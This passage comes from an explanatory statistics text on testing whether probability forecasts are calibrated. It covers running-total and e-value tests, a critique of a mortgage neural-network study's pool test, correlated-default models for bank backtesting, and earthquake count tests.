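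The height of the line at a given point means little, because it includes errors from all the lower forecasts. Tygert warns that random walks often appear to drift, so readers should trust only long, steep stretches. To show how much movement to expect from chance, Tygert draws a triangle at the start of the plot. Its height is based on the standard deviation of the total count. For the phone company, that standard deviation is 8.9.

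Two statistics summarise the plot. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the running total's greatest distance from zero. The Kuiper statistic is the running total's highest value minus its lowest, including the zero at the start. This equals the largest gap between the observed and expected counts over any unbroken range of forecasts, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the range's boundaries in advance.

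The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Kuiper statistics are both 16 for the phone company, or 1.79 after dividing by 8.9. Counting one customer at a time, with ties in random order, could make them slightly larger. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues report that calibrated forecasts average about 1.25 for Kolmogorov–Smirnov and 1.60 for Kuiper. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value is about 0.15, so that test would miss an error that the chi-square test detects easily.

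The test misses it because it allows the total count to drift by chance. If the total can easily end 9 above or below zero, a peak of 16 along the way is not very unusual. But this running total ended at exactly zero, and a random path that ends at zero rarely gets as far as 16 from it.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau's bridge test uses this fact. It first tests the total count. It then subtracts a straight line from the running total so that the path ends at zero, and tests the path's greatest remaining distance from zero. If the forecasts are right, the two results are independent in large samples, so the tester can combine their p-values. For the phone company, the p-values are 1 for the total and 0.003 for the path, and the combined p-value is 0.02.

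Sadatsafavi and Petkau also applied the test to real patients. They built two models of death within 30 days of a heart attack, one from 17,796 patients outside the US and the other from only 500 of them. They tested both on 23,034 US patients. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.814 and 0.810, and the observed number of deaths did not differ significantly from the total predicted by either model.

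The bridge test gave a p-value of 0.27 for the large-sample model and less than 0.001 for the small-sample model. The small-sample model's running total formed an arch that peaked at a forecast of 23%. Above that level, its forecasts were too high by an average of 8.6 percentage points, and below it they were too low by an average of 0.4 points. The small underestimates for the many low-risk patients offset the larger overestimates for the few high-risk patients.

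*Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025) extends these running-total methods to predictions of how much a treatment will help each patient.

### Isotonic reliability curves

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate of events against the forecast probability, so calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. Most diagrams group the forecasts, so their appearance can depend on the choice of groups, as the result of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test does. Dimitriadis and colleagues show this with 92 days of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The diagrams for one forecasting method look very different with 9, 10 and 11 groups.

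Their alternative, CORP, forms the groups with the merging algorithm they also use to split the Brier score, so the curve never falls as the forecast rises. The phone company's rates rise from 12% to 68% without a fall, so CORP would keep its five groups unchanged. If only 10 customers had cancelled in the second group, CORP would have merged it with the first and assigned both a rate of 11%.

For Niamey, CORP produced two wide groups of forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It rained on 12.5% of days with forecasts between about 17% and 38%, and on 48% of days with forecasts between about 40% and 81%.

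With so few days, some of these differences could be due to chance. CORP therefore adds one of two bands to the diagram. A consistency band surrounds the diagonal and shows where the curve would probably lie if the forecasts were calibrated. A confidence band surrounds the curve and shows the plausible range of true rates. Both assume that the cases are independent.

The curve needs a lot of data when nearly every forecast is different, because its error then shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, and halving it takes eight times as many cases. With only a few distinct forecasts, halving the error takes four times as many. The ends of the curve need care, because the lowest forecasts get a rate of exactly zero if no events happened among them.

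### Betting against the forecasts

Henzi and colleagues replaced the p-value with an e-value, which is the result of an imaginary bet. A sceptic starts with $1. For each case, she chooses her own probability q before she sees the outcome. Her money is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it does not. If the forecast p is right, the average multiplier is

p × q/p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.

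If the forecasts are correct, she can't expect to make money, and her chance of finishing with $20 or more is at most 5%. An e-value of 20 is therefore enough to reject the forecasts at the 5% level.

Suppose she had decided in advance to use 68% for the phone company's top group. Each cancellation multiplies her money by 0.85, and each customer who stays multiplies it by 1.6. After 68 cancellations she has about $54. If 80 had cancelled, as the company expected, she would have about 3 cents.

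Nobody knows in advance which q to use, so the tester fits an isotonic curve to a random half of the cases and uses it to bet on the other half, then repeats this many times and averages the results. The tester doesn't have to choose groups, and can multiply the e-value by the e-value from next year's cases and still have a valid test.

For the Taiwanese credit card customers, the uncorrected forecasts had an e-value of 7 × 10²⁸. Refitting the model with twice as much data barely helped. An isotonic correction reduced the e-value to 20.04, and averaging 100 such corrections, each fitted to a random resample, reduced it to 6.1. These e-values were calculated on customers whose data were not used to fit the corrections, so the reductions are good evidence that the corrections removed most of the error.

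This test also still involves some luck. When Henzi and colleagues repeated the calculation behind the e-value of 20.04 with different random splits, nearly all the results fell between 16 and 27, and only some of those would reject the forecasts.

### How the tests compare

The phone company's forecasts give very different results under different tests. The table includes Spiegelhalter's test, which compares the Brier score with its expected value.

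| Test | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | z = 0 | 1 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 1.79 | 0.15 |
| Bridge test | two parts | 0.02 |
| Chi-square for five groups | 23.2 | 0.0003 |
| Intercept and slope together | 19.1 | 0.00007 |
| Spiegelhalter's test | z = 4.3 | 0.00002 |

The last two tests do best because they are most sensitive to forecasts that are too extreme in a simple, regular way, but they could miss a more complicated error.

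Sadatsafavi and Petkau's simulations compared four tests on samples of 100, 250 and 1,000 cases, with 2,500 runs for each setting. When a straight line on the log odds scale described the error exactly, the joint test of the intercept and slope was the most powerful, as expected from theory. The bridge test came second in almost every setting, ahead of the Hosmer–Lemeshow and Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests. When the error followed a curve, the joint test sometimes had little power. The bridge test again beat the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, except when only the overall level was wrong.

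The p-values from both running-total tests were reliable once the variance of the total count reached about 30, which took between 40 and 72 events. With less data, a tester can simulate outcomes from the forecasts instead.

In Henzi and colleagues' simulations, the e-value test rejected correct forecasts in at most 1% of samples, compared with 4.5% to 6.2% for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. It also detected fewer real errors, and needed more than 2,000 cases to detect slight ones reliably. Henzi and colleagues argue that the Hosmer–Lemeshow test is often so powerful in huge samples that it rejects forecasts that are good enough. But a less sensitive test still doesn't measure how large the errors are, which a tester with a huge sample needs to know.

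Two studies from 2026 are more critical of the e-value test. Ebrahim and El-Kotory compared more than 20 tests on samples of 200 to 5,000 cases. The e-value test rejected almost no correct models but missed real errors, while the Hosmer–Lemeshow test had a reasonable rate of false alarms but mediocre power. In *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, Ebrahim (2026) examined a slightly wrong model with 1,000 cases. Most e-values were between 0 and 1, so the sceptic usually lost money betting against the model.

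Ebrahim and El-Kotory recommend five tests. The Stute–Zhu test uses a running total in order of the forecasts and simulates outcomes to find the p-value. The GiViTI test extends the intercept and slope to a flexible curve. The other three are harder to use on someone else's forecasts because they require the model's inputs. These recommendations, like the paper's criticism of Spiegelhalter's test, come from models tested on the data used to fit them, so they are only a rough guide to how the tests perform on new cases.

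Even the recommended tests can miss a flawed model. Ebrahim and El-Kotory applied them to a model of low birth weight in 188 births. The model omitted two interactions that earlier researchers had found, yet all five tests gave p-values above 0.1, and the calibration intercept and slope were almost perfect. A smoothed reliability curve deviated from the diagonal in both directions, and moved back towards it when they added the interactions. They conclude that testers should always check a curve too. This is sensible, but with only 58 low-weight babies, a curve can also deviate by chance.

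## Two million mortgages sorted by a model's own probabilities

*Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (Sirignano, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2015) sorts two million American home loans by the probabilities a model gave them and concludes from the result that those probabilities were wrong. The conclusion is probably right, but the sorted loans support it less firmly than the paper suggests. The figures here come from the March 2018 revision.

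They counted prepayments, which happen when a borrower pays off the whole loan early, usually by refinancing or selling the house. Investors who own the loan then lose the future interest and may have to reinvest the money at a lower rate.

### How the test worked

The data covered over 120 million mortgages from 1995 to 2014, with 272 inputs for each loan each month, such as the borrower's credit score, the remaining balance and the local unemployment rate. Each month a loan was in one of seven states: current (payments up to date), 30 days late, 60 days late, at least 90 days late, in foreclosure, owned by the lender after foreclosure, or paid off.

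Sirignano and colleagues compared how well a logistic regression and a neural network with five hidden layers forecast each loan's state the following month from the same inputs. The logistic regression gives each input a fixed weight, while the network can fit curves and combinations of inputs. That flexibility matters for prepayment because borrowers respond abruptly to interest rates. The network's monthly probability of prepayment is almost zero when a loan's rate is below the market rate, but jumps to about 3% when the two are roughly equal.

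They fitted the models to data up to October 2012 and tested them on data from November 2012 to May 2014. To forecast 12 months ahead, they chained twelve monthly forecasts and held economic inputs, such as mortgage rates and unemployment, at their starting values.

They sorted the two million loans in four ways: by credit score, by interest rate, by the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and by the logistic regression's probability that the loan would be current after 12 months. Each time, they divided the sorted loans into 2,000 pools of 1,000 and plotted every pool's observed prepayments on the horizontal axis and its predicted prepayments on the vertical axis. If the forecasts were correct, the points would lie close to the diagonal, because in a pool where 17% of the loans are expected to prepay, the count has a standard deviation of only about 12.

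### Two warning signs in the sorted pools

In all four plots, the network's forecasts were closer to the diagonal than those of the logistic regression, which tended to predict too many prepayments. In the fourth plot, the observed counts also covered only a narrow range, and the logistic regression's predicted counts did not rise with them. Sirignano and colleagues argued that the probabilities must be inaccurate, because accurate ones would have produced pools of very different quality and a rising line.

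Suppose the logistic regression predicts 50 prepayments in one pool and 400 in another. If it is right, the observed counts will usually be within about 14 of 50 and 31 of 400. If about 170 loans prepay in each pool instead, the model has predicted a large difference that does not exist, which is the flat pattern from the phone company example.

### Scores for single loans and totals for portfolios

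Sirignano and colleagues also divided 500,000 loans into 50 portfolios of 10,000 and compared predicted and observed prepayments over 12 months. The next table shows the averages alongside the scores for single loans.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss for all seven states, one month ahead | 0.1805 | 0.1670 |
| AUC for prepayment of current loans, one month ahead | 0.65 | 0.74 |
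| Expected prepayments per portfolio, 12 months | 2,854 | 1,457 |
| Observed prepayments per portfolio, 12 months | 1,724 | 1,724 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| Average gap, ignoring its sign | 1,186 | 279 |
| Average gap in forecast standard deviations | 2.4 | 1.9 |

The network scored better than logistic regression on individual loans, but its log loss was only 7% lower. That difference would not lead an investor to expect the logistic regression to predict 66% too many prepayments. An average of eight such networks did slightly better than the single network, with a log loss of 0.1654 and an AUC of 0.76.

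A large error in the total can have little effect on the log loss. The logistic regression predicted that 28.5% of loans would prepay within a year, equivalent to about 2.8% a month, but 17.2% did, or about 1.6% a month. By a rough calculation, forecasting 2.8% every month when the true probability is 1.6% raises the log loss by only about 0.003, less than 2% of the logistic regression's score.

However, the table's scores are for forecasts one month ahead, which used the latest economic conditions, while its totals are for a year ahead. The totals therefore also include errors from chaining the forecasts together and from economic changes during the year. The logistic regression's monthly forecasts may have been better calibrated than its annual total suggests. It would be fairer to add up the one-month forecasts for a single month and compare the sum with that month's prepayments.

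### Sorting by one event and counting another

The fourth ordering used the probability of staying current, but the plot counted prepayments. A loan can stop being current because the borrower prepays or falls behind, so the loans least likely to stay current are not necessarily the ones most likely to prepay.

Sirignano and colleagues report how often loans moved between states each month. Applying those average rates for twelve months gives the following approximate results.

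| State at the start | Current after 12 months | Paid off within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 76% | 18% |
| 30 days late | 65% | 17% |
| 60 days late | 47% | 15% |
| At least 90 days late | 32% | 15% |
| In foreclosure | 21% | 13% |

A forecaster might know only each loan's state and give it the correct probabilities in this table. Sorting the loans by their probability of staying current would then produce pools where that probability ranges from 21% to 76%. Prepayments would range only from about 130 to 180 per pool, with the most among the loans most likely to stay current. Correct forecasts can therefore produce a narrow range of observed prepayments when loans are sorted this way.

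The ordering still carries some information about prepayment, because most loans are current and prepayment is the main reason they stop being current. Another test used each model to select, from a set of 100,000 loans, the 20,000 with the highest predicted probability of staying current. Within a year, 8.1% of the loans selected with the logistic regression had prepaid, compared with 4.1% of those selected with the network. Both figures are well below the 17.2% in the 50 portfolios. The samples differ, but they come from the same test period, so the logistic regression's ordering probably did separate the loans by prepayment risk to some extent. If the two million loans behaved the same way, the 400 pools that the logistic regression ranked safest would average about 80 prepayments each and the rest about 195.

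Sorting the loans by their 12-month probability of prepayment would have avoided this problem, and flat observed counts would then have been much harder to explain away.

### Narrow ranges and missing slopes

Even with the right ordering, a narrow range of observed counts shows weak discrimination, not poor calibration. The tester must compare the observed range with the predicted one. If the model predicts between 160 and 185 prepayments in every pool, observed counts in that range are a success.

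The missing slope is better evidence against the logistic regression, because correct prepayment forecasts would roughly match the observed counts in any ordering of the mortgages that uses only information available at the start. Ordering them by the chance of staying current makes the comparison less sensitive, but it is still fair.

### One year of interest rates

The test period lasted 19 months, so all the 12-month forecasts started within about seven months of each other, and the 2,000 pools experienced nearly the same economy. Sirignano and colleagues say this is why the logistic regression's forecasts were too high in pool after pool. The forecasts all depended on the same national mortgage rate, so a change that made one too high would probably do the same to the others.

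The average rate on a new 30-year mortgage in the United States rose from about 3.4% in January 2013 to about 4.5% in August, which would have had this effect because it made refinancing less attractive. Forecasts that held the rate at its earlier level could not account for the rise.

The 2,000 pools are therefore much closer to one test of the overall level than to 2,000 separate tests. But the year cannot explain the whole error, because the network had the same frozen inputs and its predictions were much closer. The year is also a less likely explanation for the missing slope, because a change in interest rates that affects every borrower mostly moves all the pools in the same direction. The test cannot establish whether the network would also have predicted the total better in a year when rates fell.

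### The neural network's own error

The network looks accurate compared with the logistic regression, but it predicted too few prepayments. Its average gap of 279 is only slightly larger than 267, the difference between its average expected and observed counts, so nearly all of the error was in that direction.

If the loans were independent, the network's count for a portfolio of 10,000 would have a standard deviation of at most about 35, and a gap of 279 would be eight times that. Sirignano and colleagues allowed a wider margin for these portfolio forecasts by simulating many possible paths for the mortgage rate instead of holding it constant, though they kept the other economic inputs fixed. Dividing the network's average gap by its standardized gap of 1.9 suggests a typical standard deviation of about 150. The same calculation gives about 500 for the logistic regression, which is why its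 standardized gap of 2.4 is only a little larger than the network's although its actual gap was four times as large.

Even by this wider margin, the network did poorly. If a forecast distribution is right and roughly normal, the absolute gap averages about 0.8 standard deviations. The network's average was 1.9. If the 50 portfolios were independent, a correct forecast would almost never produce such an average. But the portfolios shared the same interest rates, so the result is closer to a single draw, and a single draw falls at least 1.9 standard deviations from the mean about 6% of the time. The network's margin of error was probably too narrow, or its forecasts too low, but one year is not enough to be sure.

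Sirignano and colleagues plot several individual portfolios in which the observed count falls near the centre of the network's distribution. These plots give a more favourable impression of the network, but the portfolios were not typical, since the average gap was 1.9 standard deviations.

The pool test was also easier for the network than for the rival model, because none of the four orderings used the network's own probabilities. Anyone planning to rely on the network would want to sort the loans by its prepayment forecasts and check whether the highest forecasts were too high.

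### The journal version and newer mortgage models

Sadhwani, Giesecke and Sirignano (2021) published a later version in the *Journal of Financial Econometrics*. It keeps the same pool test, numbers and argument about the fourth ordering. Sadhwani and colleagues now call the logistic regression's pool forecasts "systematically biased" in the main text, and still attribute the upward bias to the shared economic inputs in a footnote. They also argue that better pool forecasts would make prices for mortgage-backed securities more accurate.

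In a newer study covering more years, *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2024) forecast defaults instead of prepayments. They used about 539,000 mortgages from Freddie Mac, a company that buys and guarantees home loans. For each year from 2008 to 2022, they fitted five models to data from all the earlier years and predicted that year's defaults. They also predicted the total loss, which is the sum of the unpaid balances on the loans that defaulted. Comparing predicted and actual losses is a count check with each loan weighted by its unpaid balance.

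Some of the models were linear and others used decision trees. All but the simplest included regional effects, which capture local risks missing from the other inputs. In two models, these effects could change over time.

| Model | AUC | Brier score | Typical error in the yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.768 | 0.0166 | $427 million |
| Linear, fixed regional effects | 0.770 | 0.0166 | $418 million |
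| Linear, changing regional effects | 0.771 | 0.0170 | $562 million |
| Trees, fixed regional effects | 0.772 | 0.0163 | $382 million |
| Trees, changing regional effects | 0.777 | 0.0166 | $496 million |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error over the 15 years.)

The model with the highest AUC was one of the worst at predicting the total yearly loss. Its error was 16% larger than that of the simplest model, which had the lowest AUC. The Brier scores of all five models were within 4% of each other, but the largest portfolio error was 47% above the smallest.

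Kündig and Sigrist caution that 15 years provide few independent observations, so a single year can strongly affect the result. Defaults jumped in 2020 because of the covid-19 pandemic, and the models with changing regional effects greatly overestimated the losses for 2021. Those models' poor totals may partly reflect that one unusual year.

The study also sorted the forecasts into 20 probability groups. The predicted and observed default rates differed by an average of 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the model. That is large given that about 1.6% of the loans defaulted in an average year, but the measure doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low.

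Two of the researchers behind the original mortgage study have since developed another model, described in *A Set-Sequence Model for Time Series* (Epstein, Sadhwani and Giesecke, 2025). It adds a summary of all the loans in the same month to each loan's inputs, so it can respond to problems that affect many borrowers at once. On loans from four ZIP codes in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2022, its log loss was 0.200, compared with 0.205 for a five-layer network like the earlier one and 0.225 for logistic regression. These scores are for single loans one month ahead, so a lender forecasting a year's prepayments or defaults would still have to check the model's annual totals.

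## Allowing for events that happen together

The calculations so far assume that events are independent. Borrowers' defaults are not, because a recession can cause many of them in the same year and a good year can prevent many. This dependence doesn't change the expected count, but it makes very high and very low counts more likely. Even when the forecasts are correct, the observed count can therefore differ from the expected count by far more than would be likely under the binomial distribution.

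Suppose n cases have the same probability p, and any two outcomes have a correlation of r, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that both events always happen together. The variance of the count is the sum of the n separate variances, p(1 − p) each, plus a covariance of r × p(1 − p) for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of cases. This gives

variance = np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The last factor is 1 if r is zero. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent cases that would measure the event rate with the same precision. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, however many cases there are.

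For borrowers with a PD of 5%, a plausible value of r is 0.012. Even a value this small can matter in a large portfolio, which contains millions of pairs of borrowers.

| Loans | Expected defaults | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r is 0.012 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.9 | 25 | 77 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 22 | 240 | 83 |
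| 100,000 | 5,000 | 69 | 2,390 | 83 |

One year of data on 10,000 loans therefore provides about as much information as data on 83 independent loans, and another 90,000 loans would add almost none.

The lender who expected 100 defaults among 2,000 borrowers and saw 140 had a z-score of 4.1. If r is 0.012, the standard deviation rises from 9.75 to about 49 and the z-score falls to 0.8, leaving almost no evidence against the 5% forecast.

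Events can also be negatively correlated, which narrows the range of likely counts. For example, when a forecaster gives each candidate in an election a chance of winning, the observed count is always 1 because exactly one candidate wins.

### The one-factor default model

The value of 0.012 comes from a model by Oldrich Vasicek, which also underlies the Basel formulas for bank capital. It has four steps.

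1. Give each borrower a score for the year, √ρ × X + √(1 − ρ) × ξ. X is the state of the economy and is the same for everyone, while ξ is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Set a threshold t so that a score falls below it with a probability equal to the PD. For a PD of 5%, t is −1.645. Borrowers below the threshold default.
3. Hold X fixed. The borrowers now differ only in their own luck, so they default independently, each with probability Φ((t − √ρ × X) / √(1 − ρ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
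4. The count for that value of X is binomial. Average these binomial distributions over all values of X, weighted by how likely each value is.

The parameter ρ is the correlation between two borrowers' scores. Bankers call it the asset correlation because the score stands for the value of a borrower's assets. If the PD and the asset correlation are both 5%, the probability of default depends on the economy as follows.

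| State of the economy (X) | Probability of default |
|---|---|
| +2, very good | 1.6% |
| +1 | 2.8% |
| 0, typical | 4.6% |
| −1 | 7.2% |
| −2, very bad | 11.0% |

The average over all states is 5%, but most years have slightly fewer defaults than expected and a few have many more. Testers should therefore take their limits from the model's distribution, because using a z-score means assuming a symmetrical one.

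The correlation between defaults is much smaller than the correlation between scores. Two borrowers both default only if both scores fall in the bottom 5%. The chance of that is 0.25% if the scores are independent and about 0.31% if the asset correlation is 5%. In the second case, the correlation between defaults, r, is about 0.012.

In this model, the lender's 140 defaults are unremarkable. If the 5% forecast is right, 140 or more borrowers will default in about 18% of years.

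### Traffic-light tests

In *A traffic lights approach to PD validation*, Tasche (2003) used the one-factor model to set limits for a bank's default count. The light is green if the count is within the 95% limit, yellow if it is between the 95% and 99.9% limits, and red if it is higher. A yellow light means the forecast and the outcome don't match well, but chance could still explain the difference. A red light means the forecast was almost certainly wrong.

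The next table shows the limits for 1,000 loans with a PD of 1%, which gives an expected count of 10. Where there are two figures, they come from two approximations that Tasche devised because the spreadsheets of the time could not calculate the exact distribution.

| Asset correlation | 95% limit | 99.9% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 21 |
| 5% | 24 or 25 | 47 or 50 |
| 20% | 39 or 42 | 118 or 148 |

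The result can depend on the correlation chosen. If defaults were independent, the lender with 140 defaults would get a red light, because the 99.9% limit is about 131. With an asset correlation of 5%, it would get a green light, because the 95% limit is about 192.

Tasche thought a correlation of 5% was suitable for Germany and advised against going above 24%, the highest value in the Basel rules. A bank that wants to pass has a reason to argue for a high correlation. At 20%, more than 100 of the 1,000 loans would have to default before the light turned red, although the bank had forecast 10, so the test would rarely catch even a serious error.

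### European banks under different assumptions

*Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data*, the European Banking Authority (EBA) staff paper of April 2026, shows how much these assumptions matter for real banks. It covers loans by 45 banks to small and medium-sized companies from 2017 to 2024. It includes 2,250 rating grades, counting each grade once for every year it appears, with an average of 3,670 borrowers per grade.

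Overall, the banks' forecasts were cautious. The average predicted probability of default (PD), weighted by loan size, was between 1.2 and 1.9 times the actual default rate in every year. But one bank's caution does not protect another bank's creditors, so the researchers tested each grade separately for PDs that were too low. The ordinary binomial test rejected 301 grades at the 5% level, and these held 16.7% of the money at risk.

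Some of those rejections were narrow. In one grade with 9,493 companies and a PD of 1.54%, the bank expected 146 defaults and 166 occurred. The grade would have passed with a PD of about 1.58%. It contained about €29 billion of loans and added 3.7 percentage points to the flagged share for 2023.

The researchers then allowed for two kinds of correlation. Asset correlation links borrowers within a year, as in Vasicek's model. Serial correlation links one year's economy to the next, so bad years tend to follow bad years. For 200 loans with a PD of 5%, the expected count is 10 and the 95% limit rises as follows.

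| Asset correlation | Serial correlation | 95% limit | Default rate at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 0 | 20 | 10% |
| 5% | 60% | 22 | 11% |
| 5% | 80% | 27 | 13.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 34 | 17% |

The limit rises from 20 to 27 because the researchers let the variance of the shared factor grow with the serial correlation. When that correlation is 80%, the variance is 2.8 times its usual value, which has the same effect on a single year as raising the asset correlation from 5% to about 13%. In other versions of the model, the variance stays at 1, and serial correlation would leave the single-year limit at 20. The researchers acknowledge this difference and say they chose their version to show how far the upper tail can extend.

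They also simulated a million portfolios for each of many settings, all with correct PDs, so a test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of them. With an asset correlation of 5% and a PD of 5%, the binomial test rejected 21.9% of portfolios of 500 borrowers and 36.8% of portfolios of 10,000. The rate rose with portfolio size because adding borrowers narrowed the binomial limits without reducing the common shock. When the serial correlation was 80%, correcting for asset correlation alone still left up to 11.9% false rejections. Correcting for both brought the rate back to about 5%, as expected, because the simulations and the corrected test used the same model and parameters.

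Applied to the real banks, the corrected test flagged far fewer loans.

| Assumed asset correlation | Assumed serial correlation | Share of exposures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16.7% |
| 1% | 40% | 11.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 80% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 80% | 2.9% |

The correction also reduced the effect on capital. The banks' combined Tier 1 ratio, which is their core capital divided by their risk-weighted assets, was 15.7%. Raising the PDs in the flagged grades just enough to pass would have lowered it by about 0.10 percentage points under the binomial test, and by about 0.04 under the corrected test with correlations of 5% and 80%.

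The researchers assumed these correlations because eight years of data are too few to estimate them. They took the values of 5% to 10% and 80% from earlier studies. Their own data suggested a serial correlation of about 40%, but they chose 80% to show a wide range of outcomes. The figure of about 3% is therefore near the lenient end of the range. The data are not enough to tell whether the other 13% of exposures had inaccurate forecasts or were unlucky.

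Repeated failures are harder to attribute to chance. At one bank, the binomial test flagged more than half of the exposures in every year from 2018 to 2024, while eight of the 45 banks had no flagged exposures in any year. The banks lend in different countries, so they did not all face the same shocks, but a supervisor would have good reason to look first at the bank that was flagged every year.

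### What the spread of counts reveals

Because common shocks spread the counts out, a tester can use the spread over many periods to check whether the events were independent.

*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie and colleagues, 2007) did this for 2,770 American non-financial companies between 1979 and 2004, of which 495 defaulted. The model updated each company's default risk every month from four inputs: the gap between the company's assets and its debts, its share price return over the past year, the return on the stock market, and the interest rate on Treasury bills. Because these inputs worsen in a recession, the forecasts already allowed for much of the clustering of defaults. The researchers wanted to know whether any clustering was left.

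Calendar years would have been awkward to compare because the expected number of defaults was much higher in some than in others. Das and colleagues therefore added up the forecasts month by month and started a new period whenever the sum reached a fixed number, such as 8. If the forecasts were right and the defaults were otherwise independent, the count in each period would follow a Poisson distribution with a mean and variance of 8.

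| Expected defaults per period | Number of periods | Average observed | Variance observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 230 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 116 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| 6 | 77 | 6.3 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 58 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 46 | 10.4 | 20.1 |

The averages look fine. The model predicted 470.6 defaults in total, close to the 495 observed, though this is partly because the researchers had fitted it to the same data. The variances are too large, and the excess grows with the length of the period. For periods of 8, the squared gaps between predicted and observed counts, each divided by 8, added up to 107. If defaults were independent, the sum would be about 57, and the chance of one as large as 107 would be about one in 10,000.

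To produce that variance, the true default rate would have to vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of about 30%. Except in the shortest periods, the errors also persisted from one period to the next, with a coefficient of about 0.3, so a high count tended to follow another high count.

Das and colleagues point out that they tested the forecasts and the independence of the defaults together. One company's default may have caused others, or the model may have lacked an input that affected many companies. They found some evidence for a missing input, because defaults exceeded the forecasts when industrial production was growing slowly. Adding industrial production to the model reduced the excess clustering only slightly.

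#### The challenge to the result

In *Correlation in corporate defaults*, Lando and Nielsen (2010) ran the same tests on almost the same defaults with a different forecasting model and could not reject independence. In *Essays on Correlation Modelling*, Nielsen (2011) reports that they first reproduced the earlier rejection with the original model's inputs, using 2,557 industrial companies over 24 years. When they used a fuller set of inputs, they could no longer reject independence. They concluded that the test mainly detects errors in the forecasts.

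They also showed that the test can miss contagion. Suppose one company's default lowers a supplier's share price, and the supplier then defaults. If the model uses share prices, it raises the supplier's forecast probability of default before the supplier defaults, so the expected count rises along with the observed one. Lando and Nielsen looked for contagion with other methods and found little.

Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, changed the forecasts in two ways. Companies often default by missing an interest payment, and most bonds pay interest on the 1st or the 15th of the month. More than half of the defaults fell around those dates, so Kramer and Löffler built this pattern into the forecasts. They also fitted the model only to the previous five years, as a bank would have had to do at the time. After both changes, most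 of the tests no longer rejected independence. Kramer and Löffler attributed the one exception to forecasts that were too high.

These results weaken the case for contagion, but they don't justify using binomial limits for a year's defaults. The models in all three studies used new information every month. A lender who fixes PDs in January uses no later information, and a recession that begins in March will raise defaults throughout the portfolio. Whether events are independent depends on what the forecasts already take into account. The forecasts for the two million mortgages sorted into pools had the same problem, because they held interest rates fixed while rates rose for everyone.

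### A hidden common factor

Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009), in *Frailty Correlated Default*, accepted that a model will always lack some important input. They added a hidden factor, called frailty, that raises or lowers every company's default risk together and drifts over time. Because it can't be observed directly, they inferred its level from whether recent defaults had been more or less frequent than predicted from the other inputs. They estimated that it made defaults about three times as likely in 2001 as in 1995.

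They then calculated the distribution of defaults over five years for the 1,813 companies in their data at the start of 1998. Each company's default risk is the same in every version of the model in the next table. The versions differ only in how much of the hidden factor the companies share.

| What the companies share | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, each has its own hidden factor | 144 | 150 |
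| The starting level only | 180 | 204 |
| The starting level and later changes | 216 | 265 |

The actual number of defaults was 195. That would have been practically impossible without a shared factor, but with one it was at about the 91st percentile, which is bad but not extraordinary. The second row shows that uncertainty about current conditions matters even if they don't change afterwards, because a forecaster who misjudges them makes the same error for every company.

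Duffie and colleagues had estimated the model from data that included those five years, so the comparison is biased in its favour. They also checked the one-year counts from 1980 to 2003 by finding the percentile of each year's observed count in the distribution predicted for that year. Without the hidden factor, the percentiles bunched near 0 and 100. The count for 1994 was below the 1st percentile, and those for 1990 and 2001 were above the 99.9th. With the hidden factor, the percentiles were spread fairly evenly.

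The hidden factor barely changed how well the model ranked individual companies. An investor who compared the two models only on ranking would have seen no reason to prefer the one with the hidden factor, even though it gave a more realistic chance of a very bad year.

### Counting earthquakes

Seismologists have the same difficulty with aftershocks. Their number test compares the number of earthquakes above a given magnitude in a region with the number a model predicted. It is one of the standard tests of the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group that evaluates earthquake forecasts.

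The original version assumes that counts follow a Poisson distribution. Under that assumption, if a model predicts 20 earthquakes, the observed count should fall between 12 and 29 with about 95% probability. But one large earthquake can set off dozens of others, so counts vary much more than this. A model with the right long-term average can fail the test because of a single active sequence or a quiet period.

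One remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter for the spread. Its variance is μ + μ²/k, where μ is the expected count and k is estimated from past variation. With μ = 20 and k = 5, the variance is 100 instead of the Poisson value of 20, and the 95% range widens to between 5 and 43. A count of 35, which would fail the Poisson test, is within this range.

Some newer models simulate thousands of possible earthquake histories, including aftershocks, instead of using a formula for the distribution of counts. The tester checks where the observed count falls among the simulated counts. Because the spread of those counts comes from the forecast, a modeller can't blame a failure on a distribution that the tester chose.

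### Testing over several periods

Adding years of data helps much more than adding loans. If the forecast is 5% and the true probability is 7%, 475 independent borrowers are enough for an average z-score of 2. But when r is 0.012, a single year never provides more information than about 83 independent borrowers would, so the lender needs about six years. For an 80% chance of detecting the error, the lender needs about 13 years, even with an enormous portfolio. These figures assume that the years are independent, and they are too low if bad years tend to follow one another.

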